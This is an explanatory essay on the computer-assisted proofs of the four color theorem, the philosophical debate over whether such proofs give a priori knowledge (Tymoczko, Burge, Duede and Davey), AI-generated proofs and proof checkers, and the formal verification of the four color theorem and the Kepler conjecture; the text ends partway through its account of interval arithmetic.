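# The Four Color Theorem, Computer Proof and Trust in Machine Reasoning

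## How was the four color theorem proved by computer, and what did Tymoczko object to?

The four color theorem states that four colors are enough to color any map on a flat surface so that neighboring countries get different colors. Countries are neighbors if they share a stretch of border, not just a point, and each country must be in one piece. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852, after noticing that four colors were enough for the counties of England. It stayed open until 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof that had taken about 1,200 hours of computer time. This was the first major *computer-assisted proof*, in which a computer carries out steps that people have not checked by hand. Three years later, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians who accept such a proof have changed what they mean by "proof".

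Tymoczko started a dispute about what kind of knowledge mathematics is, and it has returned now that AI systems produce proofs too long for anyone to read. Much of the dispute depends on what the computer contributed in 1976, and understanding that takes some mathematics.

### Maps, graphs and Kempe's mistake

A map can be turned into a graph by putting a point (*vertex*) inside each country and joining two points with a line (*edge*) whenever their countries share a border. This graph is *planar*, meaning it can be drawn on a flat sheet with no edges crossing. Coloring the map then means coloring the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same color. Adding edges can only make this harder, so it is enough to prove the theorem for *triangulations*, planar graphs in which every region, including the one outside, has exactly three edges around it.

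The proof starts from Leonhard Euler's eighteenth-century formula, V − E + R = 2, which holds for any connected planar graph with V vertices, E edges and R regions. If the graph has at least three vertices, each region has at least three edges around it. Each edge borders at most two regions, so 3R ≤ 2E. Substituting this into Euler's formula gives E ≤ 3V − 6. The *degree* of a vertex is its number of neighbors. The sum of all the degrees counts every edge twice, so it equals 2E, which is at most 6V − 12. The average degree is therefore below six, so at least one vertex has five neighbors or fewer. In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, the graph theorist Robin Thomas uses this fact to prove in a couple of paragraphs that *five* colors always suffice.

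In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a barrister who had studied mathematics, believed he could prove that four colors are enough. He supposed the theorem false and took a *minimal counterexample*, a planar graph that needs five colors and has as few vertices as possible. Every planar graph with fewer vertices then has a four-coloring. Kempe removed a vertex v with at most five neighbors, four-colored the remaining graph, and tried to put v back. If the neighbors use at most three colors, v can take an unused one, which gives the whole graph a four-coloring and contradicts the assumption that it needs five colors.

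Suppose instead that v has four neighbors, colored red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. The red neighbor and every vertex reachable from it through red and green vertices alone form what mathematicians now call a *Kempe chain*. Swapping red and green throughout the chain keeps the coloring valid, because every vertex next to the chain but outside it is blue or yellow. If the chain doesn't include the green neighbor of v, the swap turns the red neighbor green and leaves red free for v. If the chain includes the green neighbor, it forms a loop with v that separates the blue neighbor from the yellow one. No blue–yellow chain can cross that loop, so swapping blue and yellow in the chain containing the blue neighbor turns that neighbor yellow, leaves the original yellow neighbor unchanged, and frees blue for v. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) still give this argument in *Four-Coloring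 Planar Graphs in Linear Time* and credit it to Kempe.

With five neighbors, one color has to repeat. Suppose the order around v is blue, red, blue, green, yellow. If the red neighbor has no red–green chain to the green one, or no red–yellow chain to the yellow one, a single swap frees red as before. The harder case is when both chains exist. Kempe reasoned that the red–green chain separates the second blue neighbor from the yellow one, so he could turn that blue neighbor yellow. The red–yellow chain likewise separates the first blue neighbor from the green one, so he could turn it green. Blue would then be free. Either swap works by itself, but the two chains can cross, and then a yellow vertex in one swap may lie next to a green vertex in the other, and both turn blue. Percy Heawood pointed this out in 1890, eleven years after the proof appeared, and used what remained of Kempe's argument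 to prove the five-color theorem.

### What the 1976 proof had to show

Kempe's plan was still usable despite his error. It relies on *configurations*, small clusters of vertices whose degrees in the whole graph are fixed in advance. A set of configurations is *unavoidable* if every planar triangulation contains at least one of them. Kempe's own set consisted of single vertices of degree five or less. A configuration is *reducible* if any four-coloring of the rest of the graph can be extended over it, possibly after some color swaps. An unavoidable set of reducible configurations would prove the theorem. A minimal counterexample would have to contain one of these configurations, and removing it would leave a smaller graph, which can be four-colored because the counterexample is minimal. Since the configuration is reducible, that coloring could be extended to the whole graph, contradicting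 the assumption that the graph was a counterexample.

Nobody could show that a single vertex of degree five is reducible, so mathematicians began replacing it with larger clusters. In 1913 George Birkhoff found a famous one, a diamond of four degree-five vertices surrounded by a ring of six vertices. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, explains that this ring can be colored in 31 essentially different ways. Sixteen of these colorings extend directly to the diamond, and Kempe swaps convert the other fifteen into ones that do. A configuration is *D-reducible* if every coloring of its ring either extends directly or can be converted in this way. Other configurations pass only a modified test, *C-reducibility*, which replaces the configuration with something smaller instead of just removing it, so that fewer ring colorings can occur.

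Appel and Haken's program tested this. For every coloring that an arbitrary surrounding graph might impose on the ring, it had to establish that the coloring either extends inward or can be changed into one that does by swapping colors. The work grows quickly with the size of the ring, and a ring of 14 vertices has 199,291 essentially different colorings. Some philosophical papers describe the machine as having four-colored a large number of graphs, which makes the job sound much smaller than it was, because finding one four-coloring of a small cluster is easy.

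Showing that a set is unavoidable requires a different technique, *discharging*, which the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch devised. Each vertex starts with a charge of 6 minus its degree. By Euler's formula, the charges in any triangulation add up to 12. Now suppose that a triangulation contains no configuration from the set, and that charge moves between neighboring vertices by fixed rules that keep the total unchanged. If every vertex ends with a charge of zero or below, the total cannot be 12, so no such triangulation exists.

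Paul Wernicke's 1904 set is a small example. It consists of the vertices of degree four or less, a pair of adjacent degree-five vertices, and a degree-five vertex adjacent to one of degree six. In a triangulation with none of these, every neighbor of a degree-five vertex has degree at least seven. Each degree-five vertex starts with a charge of 1 and sends one fifth to each neighbor, so it ends at zero. A degree-seven vertex starts at −1 and would need six degree-five neighbors to become positive, but among any six of its seven neighbors two are adjacent, and the assumption rules out adjacent degree-five vertices. Vertices of higher degree start with lower charges and also stay negative. So no vertex ends with a positive charge, and the set is unavoidable.

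Appel and Haken's rules were far more elaborate. They first ran discharging experiments on the computer, but late in 1975 they found that stretches of degree-six vertices blocked the movement of charge. Rather than rewrite the program, they carried out the final discharging procedure by hand. According to Wilson, it had 487 rules and required them to check some 10,000 neighborhoods of positively charged vertices on paper. The computer tested about 2,000 configurations for reducibility. If it could not show that one was reducible within a time limit (ninety minutes on the slower of two IBM machines), they replaced it with others. They estimated that a person would need about five years of 40-hour weeks to check the output for a single difficult configuration by hand.

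Sources disagree about how many configurations the proof used. According to Wilson's history, the July 1976 preprint had 1,936. Appel and Haken then removed repeats and any configuration that contained a smaller one from the list, which left 1,482 in the version printed in December 1977. They later reduced the number to 1,405. Thomas gives 1,476 for the published proof. Cook (2026), in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, repeats a figure of 1,834, which matches none of Wilson's. The difference does not affect the mathematics, since any unavoidable set of reducible configurations is enough to prove the theorem.

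### Errors, and three proofs

Before the announcement, Laurel Appel, Kenneth's daughter, spent a month reading the 700 pages of detailed working. She found about 800 mistakes, most of them typographical, and corrected all but fifty herself. Repairing the rest took five days. In the early 1980s, rumors spread that the proof had a serious flaw. They probably began with Ulrich Schmidt, a German engineering student who, while checking the discharging argument, found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to correct. Someone also noticed a drawing error in one configuration. Wilson knows of no other significant error. Appel and Haken said the proof was resilient because a configuration that turns out not to be reducible is easy to replace.

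That is reassuring up to a point. People were supposed to be able to check the discharging part, but Schmidt got through only about 40 percent of it in the year he had for his thesis, and in 1998 Thomas knew of nobody who had independently verified all of it.

Thomas had tried to verify the Appel–Haken proof with Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders and Paul Seymour, but they gave up within about a week and spent a year making a new proof on the same plan. It appeared in 1997, with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. This time a computer handled unavoidability as well as reducibility, because the four considered machines more reliable than people at long case-checking. They wrote the unavoidability part as about 13,000 lines in a formal language. A person could read any single line, but Thomas admits that he and his coauthors lacked the persistence to read them all. Other people then confirmed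 both parts with separate programs. Thomas concedes that nobody had proved the compiler correct or the hardware infallible, but he considers human error in that much case-checking far more likely than the same machine error on every system.

In March 2026 a team of six posted another computer proof, *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations and Near-Linear Time* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026), which gives a faster way to find a coloring. The method from the 1997 proof finds one reducible configuration, removes it, colors the rest by the same method, and puts the configuration back. Each round takes time proportional to the number of vertices n and removes only a few of them, so the total time is proportional to n². The new proof shows that a triangulation contains many well-separated places to reduce, and that their number grows in proportion to n. (Some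 are short cycles that split the graph into smaller coloring problems, which earlier proofs also used.) The coloring method can therefore remove a fixed fraction of the graph in each round, which cuts the time to n log n. To find so many places, the team had to search the "flat" parts of the graph, where discharging leaves no positive charge and where earlier proofs did not need to look. This required a set of 8,202 configurations, all D-reducible. In October the same team reduced the time to n, which is the best possible.

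| Proof | Configurations | Largest ring | Unavoidability checked by | Time to color n vertices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and Haken, 1976–77 | 1,482 | 14 | people | n⁴ |
| Robertson and colleagues, 1997 | 633 | 14 | computer | n² |
| Inoue and colleagues, 2026 | 8,202 | 18 | computer | n log n, later n |

The 2026 proof leaves even less for people to inspect. Its programs cover more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighborhoods by sorting them into groups, which takes a couple of hours on a machine with 256 cores. No human needs to look at the configurations. Readers are asked to verify the mathematics of the algorithms and the code that implements them. The paper reports that Google's Gemini also checked the code, but says this guarantees nothing.

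Carsten Thomassen, one of the six, says in Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof*, "What I would like is a proof without the use of a computer." He is repeating an old complaint that the case-checking does not explain *why* four colors are enough. But a hand proof along the existing lines looks hopeless. In the 1960s, Edward Moore constructed a map which implies that any unavoidable set of reducible configurations must include one with a ring of at least 12, and a ring of 12 already has 22,144 colorings.

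### Tymoczko's argument

Tymoczko's objection, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), concerned the kind of justification mathematicians now had for the theorem. He was not arguing that the theorem was doubtful, and he had no particular error in mind.

Philosophers call knowledge *a priori* when reasoning alone justifies it, as with the knowledge that 7 is prime. Knowledge is *empirical*, or *a posteriori*, when its justification comes at least partly from observation or experiment, as with the knowledge that copper conducts electricity. A proof is *surveyable* if a human mathematician can read it through and check every step. A *formal proof* is written in a fixed logical language so that every step follows an explicit rule, and a *proof checker* is a program that tests whether each step does so. Mathematicians seldom write formal proofs, but they generally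 assume that a good ordinary proof could be turned into one.

With those terms the argument goes roughly as follows, in the reconstruction that Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, give of it:

1. Proofs, as mathematicians have traditionally understood them, convince people, are surveyable, and can be formalized.
2. The proof of the four color theorem convinces people and can be formalized, but it is not surveyable, because nobody could check the reducibility calculations in a lifetime.
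3. What fills the gap is a run of a program on a physical machine. Trust in the result rests on "a complex set of empirical factors", so the run is an experiment.
4. Mathematicians therefore know the four color theorem only a posteriori, and it is the first theorem of which this is true. To go on calling it proved is to change the sense of "proof".

If this is right, then according to Tymoczko we have to give up four familiar beliefs about mathematics: that all its theorems are known a priori, that it has no empirical content, that it relies on proofs rather than experiments, unlike the natural sciences, and that its theorems are more certain than any scientific result.

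The second premise is ambiguous. Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko uses "survey" in three senses: taking in a proof at a glance, checking it step by step, and doing the calculations by hand. Many long proofs can't be taken in at a glance, and nobody calls them experiments, so the argument has to mean step-by-step checking. In that sense the premise is true of the reducibility calculations. Tymoczko observed that no computer had printed them out in full, and that a printout would be of little use to a human reader anyway.

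Tymoczko's objection was that no person could follow the whole proof, which is a separate issue from whether the proof is reliable. The hand-made part of the 1976 proof would be the more natural target for doubts about reliability, since its working papers contained those 800 mistakes and it was too long for Thomas and his colleagues to get through. Yet that part meets Tymoczko's standard, because a person with enough patience could follow it. The 1997 proof gave the computer more to do than the 1976 proof had, and according to Quanta Magazine mathematicians accepted it at once. On Tymoczko's view, their confidence could be entirely reasonable and the theorem would still be empirical, like a well-tested law of physics. He conceded that the proof could be formalized, and the computer scientist Georges Gonthier did this in 2004, but formalization does not by itself answer the objection, because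 a program did the checking there too.

Tymoczko's argument depends mostly on the third premise, which he supported with a story about Mars. Martian mathematics is much like ours until a genius named Simon arrives. Simon proves his results in the ordinary way at first, but later he justifies some steps by saying only that he has verified them himself and that the proof is too long to write down. Other Martians manage to reconstruct some of these proofs but not others. They accept the results anyway because of his prestige, and "Simon says" becomes a recognized way of establishing a theorem. Calude (2001), in *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time*, takes the moral to be that mathematicians are being invited to have faith. Tymoczko's point was milder. He thought that the Martians had stopped doing mathematics as we understand it, and that "the computer says" has the same form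 as "Simon says", since in both cases mathematicians accept a step because of its source, without having followed it. But he also thought that we have good grounds for believing the computer, of a sort the Martians lack for Simon. Those grounds are facts about how people build and program the machine, which nobody learns by proof.

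## Can a theorem be known a priori when a computer did the checking?

The best-known early replies to Tymoczko appeared in 1980, and several of them miss his main claim. Paul Teller argued that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. Teller thought that a good mathematician's proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense even if Teller can't follow it, and that the same is true of a computer's proof if it uses ordinary methods. In the passage that Secco and Pereira quote, he treats worries about errors as worries about whether the proof is correct, which mathematicians also have about human proofs.

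This is a good answer to the charge that mathematicians have changed the meaning of "proof". Any graph theorist would accept the steps of a reducibility calculation if shown them one at a time. But Tymoczko also claimed that people know the theorem only a posteriori, which is a claim about their grounds for thinking the proof correct. Those grounds include a computer run, even if the computer was carrying out an ordinary proof.

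Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also in 1980, denied that the computer had introduced anything new. They argued that calculation has an empirical side whoever does it, and that there is nothing wrong with a proof whose grounds are partly empirical. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper trusts that she copied the digits correctly and that her attention didn't lapse. If Detlefsen and Luker are right, Tymoczko was right that the four color theorem is known a posteriori but wrong to call it the first such theorem, because there had been many before it.

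A remark E. R. Swart made the same year also makes the proof look less unusual. In response to the complaint that the proof doesn't explain anything, Swart said that if so, no proof by cases does. Every such proof reduces the theorem to a finite list of cases, shows that the list is complete, and confirms that each case has the required property. The list can be short enough to check mentally or so long that only a computer can finish it. Anyone who calls the long proofs empirical and the short ones a priori has to say where one kind ends and the other begins. Tymoczko could answer that a proof becomes empirical when no human being could follow all its steps, so Swart's remark doesn't refute him.

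The logician Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko's main point, writing in 2008 that if mathematicians have established a theorem only by relying on a computer, they know it only a posteriori. He treated trust as a separate question, since a computer's report that it has found a proof may deserve more confidence than a person's. According to Appel, the audience at an early talk on the proof, at Berkeley in 1977, split by age. People over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe it of a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations. Both groups were worried about reliability, which for Prawitz does not determine whether the theorem is known a priori.

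O. Bradley Bassler distinguishes two kinds of surveyability. A proof is *locally* surveyable if people can check each step, and *globally* surveyable if they can grasp that the steps are enough to prove the theorem. The 1976 proof is more surveyable globally than locally. A mathematician can see why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would prove the theorem, and how a program tests a configuration, but cannot go through the calculations. Tymoczko assumed that anyone who has not gone through them must be relying on evidence about the machine. In 1998 the American philosopher Tyler Burge argued that this assumption was mistaken.

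### Burge's argument from memory

*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) sets out Burge's argument, which starts from the use of memory in any long proof. Halfway through, a mathematician wonders whether she has already proved a certain lemma, remembers that she has, and carries on. It is an empirical fact that she proved the lemma on her whiteboard that morning. But she does not reason that she seems to remember a proof, that her memory is usually right, and that the lemma is therefore probably true. If she did, mathematical papers would have to include claims about their authors' memories, and their results would all be empirical. She relies on the original reasoning, which memory keeps available to her without adding a premise about memory to the proof.

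The argument depends on Burge's definition of "a priori", which counts a warrant as a priori if it doesn't get its force from sense experience. Graham, in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, stresses how modest this is. A belief with an a priori warrant can be false, and empirical evidence can defeat the warrant. If the mathematician learns that a new medicine has been distorting her memory, she should stop relying on the lemma. Until then, she doesn't need evidence that her memory is sound. Burge calls this kind of warrant, which a person can have without having reasons that support it, an *entitlement*. Since memory can malfunction too, the possibility that a computer malfunctioned doesn't show that our knowledge of its results is empirical.

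Burge then generalizes from memory to other resources that serve reasoning, writing that "resources for rationality are, other things equal, to be believed." Eyesight counts as one when someone uses it to read a proof, but a thermometer does not, because trusting a thermometer goes beyond reasoning.

Burge treats Appel and Haken's computer as similar to memory. The program did what they would have done, only much faster and without getting tired. Duede and Davey wrongly describe the task as four-coloring 1,834 graphs, but the error doesn't affect the argument, because a person could also run through the colorings of a ring and try Kempe swaps. Appel and Haken could in principle have said at any moment which configuration the machine was testing and how. The printout therefore gave the result of their own method of reasoning. Burge concludes that they were entitled to believe it unless they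 had cause for doubt, and that their warrant for the theorem was a priori.

Tymoczko would object that people had to build and test the machine, and that nobody learns by pure reason that it works. Duede and Davey state the premise he had in mind as "Carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims." Burge answers that this premise is not part of the argument for the theorem. The tests establish that the machine can do our reasoning for us, and the ground for believing the theorem is then the reasoning it carried out. Similarly, an optician's tests may allow someone to read a proof without being steps in it.

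Burge doesn't extend this to every reliable source. He imagines a mathematical genius whose explanations are too opaque for anyone else to follow. If the genius has been right often enough, we have good inductive grounds for believing the next result, but we lack the a priori warrant that Appel and Haken had. Tymoczko's Martian, Simon, is much like this genius. Burge rejects Tymoczko's comparison of Simon with the computer because Appel and Haken knew exactly how their program reached its results.

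### Malmgren's objection, and Burge's change of mind

Reading a printout is in some ways more like being told something than remembering it. In 1993 Burge argued that people have a default right to accept what others tell them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* gives the argument in three steps: speech and writing are signs of thought, thought is a sign of a rational source, and we can rely on rational sources to present the truth. Burge concluded that people can sometimes know things a priori because someone told them. He thought most of us first knew the Pythagorean theorem this way, without knowing a proof, because our source knew it a priori. We need our senses to hear or read what the source says, but Burge thought that they only let us understand the words and, like memory, add nothing to the warrant.

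Malmgren (2006), in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, challenges Burge's view that the fact that a speaker uttered certain words helps to cause the listener's belief but is no part of what warrants it. She finds no good argument for this view in his papers. She takes him to assume that a perception can support a belief only if both are about the same things. We perceive sounds and marks but form beliefs about what someone has *said*, so on this assumption the perception could not support the belief. Her counterexample is that seeing the lights on in a professor's office supports the belief that the professor is in, although nobody has seen the professor. She does not think the objection applies to memory, so Burge's account of the remembered lemma could survive it.

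Graham thinks Malmgren is attacking a view Burge doesn't hold. Getting from the lights to the professor takes an inference, and Burge had always counted beliefs that we infer from observation as empirical. But when we hear a plain sentence in our own language, we immediately grasp what the speaker has asserted, without an inference of that kind.

Someone might object instead that we should never accept a source's word without evidence that the source is reliable. Burge has a stronger reply to this objection, which Malmgren leaves aside. He denies that people need to prove their own reliability before they can learn anything from perception, reasoning or memory. Someone testing her memory, for example, would have to rely on it to remember the results.

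Even on Burge's original view, though, a priori knowledge is easy to lose. Malmgren points out that a person loses it if they hear a reason for doubt and then need empirical evidence to dismiss it. A mathematician who believed the rumors of the early 1980s about the proof of the four color theorem, and then learned that Haken had repaired the mistake behind them, would afterwards know the theorem partly because of that news.

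By 2011 Burge had given up his claim that we can be warranted a priori in believing what others tell us. He now thought that perceiving words accurately is part of the skill of understanding people, so perception contributes to the warrant. A warrant with any empirical part is empirical, though he called this one "empirical, but barely empirical." According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no critic had found the problem that changed his mind. He had inferred that the warrant was independent of perception because we can remain warranted in believing what we were told even when we misidentify the utterance. He later decided that we remain warranted in such cases only because we presume so heavily that perception is reliable.

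The retraction concerned what people say to each other, but it seems to apply to printouts too, because the 1998 argument treated a printout in the same way, as something that a reader understands and accepts. Burge's later work also contains a contrast that fits this case. When someone follows a proof on a blackboard, her warrant comes from her own understanding of the mathematics, so she could misread a symbol and still learn the theorem, as long as the argument she ends up with is sound. Someone who accepts a result because a computer printed it has to read the printout correctly. If it reads "not reducible" and she misses the "not", she doesn't learn the result.

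So Tymoczko may have been right that people know the four color theorem empirically, though not for the reason he gave. On Burge's later view, the knowledge is empirical because people have to read the result. It would also be empirical if a team of human assistants had done the calculations and sent Appel and Haken a letter, as it is whenever a mathematician uses a colleague's lemma without working through the proof. This view doesn't bring back the premise about the reliability of computers. Burge still allowed that there could be creatures who communicate directly from mind to mind, without the senses, and that they could be warranted a priori in believing one another. A mathematician with a direct link from the computer to her brain might then know the theorem a priori, while a colleague who reads the same result on a screen knows it only empirically. That difference seems much too small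 to show that mathematics has become like physics.

### Neural networks and proof checkers

Duede and Davey ask whether Burge's 1998 argument also covers neural networks, including the large language models that now write proofs. They accept his conclusion about Appel and Haken but think it doesn't cover most of what such models produce.

They use two notions from the philosopher Kathleen Creel. A system is *algorithmically transparent* to the extent that people know and understand the procedure it follows, and *structurally transparent* to the extent that they can see how its code carries out that procedure. Appel and Haken's program was transparent in both ways, and so is the procedure for training a neural network. That procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce its errors, and students often program it themselves. But although anyone can look up the trained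 network's weights, nobody can generally say what rule takes it from a question to an answer.

Suppose a mathematician trains a network on many graphs, some four-colorable and some not. She tests it on new graphs and it makes no mistakes. Then she runs it on the graphs that the four color theorem depends on in Duede and Davey's simplified account, and it classifies them all as four-colorable. (A network that classifies configurations as reducible would be closer to the real proof.) She now has strong inductive grounds for believing the theorem. But she doesn't know what procedure the network followed, so she can't say that it did her reasoning for her. She is in the same position as someone who trusts the opaque genius.

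Duede and Davey's first main claim is that nobody can get a priori knowledge directly from the output of an opaque system. They allow that people can get it by checking what the system produces. If the network picked out a graph as needing five colors and people confirmed this by hand, their own check would let them know a priori that the theorem was false. Duede and Davey give a real example from the *cap set problem*. A cap set is a collection of lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The problem is to find the largest possible cap set. For n = 8, the largest known one had 496 lists. Researchers then had a language model write and improve programs that construct cap sets, and one of these programs produced a set of 512.

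This result may not be as easy for a mathematician to check as Duede and Davey say. For any two lists, only one third list would make the sum zero, so a direct check means going through 130,816 pairs and confirming that the third list is never in the set. Unless the construction has a pattern that shortens the work, most people would give that job to another program. In that case, the example resembles the four color theorem more than a proof checked by hand.

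Duede and Davey's second main claim covers cases where the output is too long for anyone to check. Suppose a language model writes out a formal proof and stores it on a disk. People can write a proof checker that goes through the proof as a person would, and they could say at any moment which inference the program is on (number 15,435, for example) and which rule it is testing. If the checker finds no errors, Duede and Davey argue, then we know a priori that there is a correct proof of the theorem, and so that the theorem is true. This knowledge comes from the checker and doesn't depend on the model's assurance or on anyone understanding how the model found the proof. If the model's output only asserts that a proof exists and the model cannot produce one, we again have only inductive grounds for believing the theorem.

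On Burge's later view, this knowledge too would be "barely empirical" rather than a priori. The model and the checker still differ, because accepting the model's output requires a premise about its track record and accepting the checker's does not. I put less weight on opacity by itself. A pupil who hears the Pythagorean theorem from a teacher doesn't follow the teacher's reasoning either, and nobody can say what procedure the teacher's brain carries out. Burge's early account suggests a better explanation, which is that the pupil's knowledge depends on the teacher's, so someone in the chain must have a good warrant for the theorem. When a network returns only a verdict, there may be no such warrant. A language model that gives pages of plausible reasoning is harder to classify, though Duede and Davey treat it the same way.

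### Is trusting a proof checker an appeal to authority?

Some mathematicians think that a successful computer check is not enough for them to know a theorem is true. Benjamin Friedman defends this view in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He wrote it in November after OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated papers, many with proofs in Lean, a widely used system for writing and checking formal proofs. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he will not *know* they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

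Friedman bases this on an account of how mathematicians become convinced. For example, one can be persuaded that a straight line can't cross a circle at three points by trying and failing to picture a line that does. He also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who refuses to believe anything until the argument forces it. Lean automates the skeptic's role, but Friedman thinks its certificate is a poor substitute for having raised the doubts oneself.

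Duede and Davey could reply that Friedman has misdescribed his own position. Appealing to an authority usually means believing something because of who said it, but Friedman knows what kind of steps the checker takes and could do any one of them himself. I doubt this would satisfy him, because he wants personal conviction, which someone else's check cannot supply. By this very strict standard, a mathematician doesn't know a colleague's theorem until she has worked through the proof, and nobody has ever known the four color theorem.

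Duede's more recent work gives Friedman some support. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede respond to the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026. They say that mathematicians value proofs because a proof gives them reasons to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's testimony, and they can, in principle, check the proof alone. A person who has seen only the checker's verdict does not have such reasons. Duede can consistently hold both views, but then the a priori knowledge that a checker provides lacks much of what mathematicians want from a proof.

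The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton object to machine-checked results on different grounds. In 1979, the year of Tymoczko's paper, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) repeat the argument against OpenAI's papers, saying that a theorem earns belief only after people have read it, criticized it, generalized it and absorbed it into their work. This standard applies to the community, so no single mathematician has to follow every step. The four color theorem meets it fairly well, since graph theorists have corrected, simplified and built on the 1976 proof without anyone reading through the reducibility calculations.

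## What did formal verification of the four color theorem and the Kepler conjecture change?

For the 1976 and 1997 proofs of the four color theorem, mathematicians wrote programs for that one theorem and then had to convince themselves that the programs did what the mathematics required. In formal verification, a general-purpose program that contains nothing about maps or colors checks the proof. Gonthier applied this method to the four color theorem. Thomas Hales then led a larger project that applied it to the Kepler conjecture, a problem about packing balls whose first proof had exhausted its referees.

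### How a proof assistant checks a step

A *proof assistant* is software for writing and checking formal proofs. The user writes a script of commands, such as "split into cases" or "simplify this equation". Small programs called *tactics* turn each command into elementary logical steps, sometimes many thousands of them. A small part of the software, the *kernel*, checks every step and accepts or rejects it. A mistake in a tactic usually produces a step that the kernel rejects. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) point out that it doesn't matter whether a person, a tactic or an AI found the steps.

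Coq (now called Rocq) and Lean treat each statement as a *type* and each proof of it as an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose f proves "if n is divisible by 4, then n is even", and x proves "n is divisible by 4". To conclude that n is even, the script applies f to x, producing the expression *f x*. The kernel checks that x proves the statement that f takes a proof of, and accepts *f x* as a proof of "n is even". If x proved that n is divisible by 6, the kernel would reject *f x*, even though n would still be even, because f only accepts proofs that n is divisible by 4. As Gonthier explains in *Formal Proof*, this rule for applying functions is the same as the logical rule *modus ponens*.

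HOL Light, which Hales used, instead represents theorems as a special kind of value in its programming language, and only the kernel can create one. According to *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017), the kernel has ten basic rules of inference and three axioms, and takes up a few hundred lines of code. HOL Light normally keeps no record of a proof's steps, whereas Coq and Lean store the whole proof as an expression, so a second program can check it later.

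### Gonthier's proof

In 2000 Gonthier set out to prove that part of the code from the 1997 proof was correct. Other people had run such programs many times, but he thought this was weak evidence because each run repeats any mistake the programmer made. He proved that the code met its specification, but he still had to show that the specification was what the rest of the proof needed. That required formalizing the entire proof, which he did in Coq. He dates its completion to 2005, though some accounts give 2004.

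Gonthier's proof depends on the ability of Coq's kernel to compute. The kernel treats two statements as the same if computation turns one into the other, so a proof that 4 = 4 also counts as a proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Gonthier wrote a program that tests whether a configuration is reducible, and proved in Coq that the configuration is reducible whenever the program returns "true". The proof for each of the 633 configurations then takes two lines, one that applies this result and one that has the kernel run the program. For the largest configurations, which have a ring of 14, the run covers about 20 million cases. The stored proof doesn't record the run, so a person who read every line would still have to redo the calculation.

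In *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, Gonthier says that formal verification removed the proof's "two weakest links". People no longer had to check by hand the combinatorial arguments or whether special-purpose programs filled the gaps correctly. They still have to read the definitions, which take about 30 lines for maps, regions and adjacency, and roughly 200 lines once the definition of the real numbers is included. They don't need to review the other 60,000 or so lines for correctness.

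Those few lines need careful reading, because the kernel does not check whether a definition means what people intend. Gonthier calls a point a corner if at least three regions meet there, and calls two regions adjacent if they touch at a point that is not a corner. Without the exception for corners, four squares around a point would all be adjacent, and together with the region outside them they would need five colors. That mistake would show up quickly, since the theorem would be false and no proof would go through. A definition of "map" that left out the difficult maps would be more dangerous, because the kernel would accept a correct proof of an easier theorem.

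Formalization also led to some new mathematics. Most accounts of the theorem use graphs drawn in the plane and sometimes rely on the picture, which a formal proof can't do. Gonthier instead used *hypermaps*, finite structures that record how to move around each country, border and corner. He defined a hypermap as planar if it satisfies a version of Euler's formula, and proved this equivalent to a discrete version of the fact that a closed curve has an inside and an outside. As far as he knew, this description of planarity was new. He thinks formalizing a proof forces people to understand why it works. That seems right about planarity, but the formal proof still explains why four colors are enough only by checking 633 cases.

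### The Kepler conjecture and its referees

In 1611 Johannes Kepler wrote that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which people stack cannonballs. That arrangement fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74 percent. In August 1998 Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof consisting of a long mathematical text and three sets of computer calculations.

A packing contains infinitely many balls, so the text divides space into cells that depend on the packing, which reduces the conjecture to a claim about one ball and its near neighbors. In the version that Hales later formalized, every ball has radius 1. A neighbor that touches the central ball gets a score of 1, and the score falls steadily to 0 as the distance between the centers grows from 2 to 2.52. The claim is that the neighbors' scores add up to at most 12.

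A cluster that broke this limit would give rise to a planar graph that meets a long list of conditions. Hales calls such graphs *tame*. The first program lists all the tame graphs. The second takes each graph and tries to show that no actual cluster of balls fits it. The distances and angles in a cluster satisfy nonlinear inequalities, which the program loosens into linear ones because those are much easier to handle. For example, x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2 become x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4, with y standing for x². No numbers satisfy the new system, so none satisfy the old one. If a loosened system has a solution, the program splits the problem into cases and tries again.

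The third program proves the nonlinear inequalities by *interval arithmetic*, which replaces a number with a range that is certain to contain it, such as 3.14 to 3.15 for π. Suppose the task is to show that x − arctan x is positive for every x from 1 to 2. Putting in the whole range gives a result between −0.11 and 1.22, which is inconclusive because it includes negative numbers. A sharper method that uses the function's derivatives narrows the result to between 0.108 and 0.927, which proves that the function is positive throughout the range.

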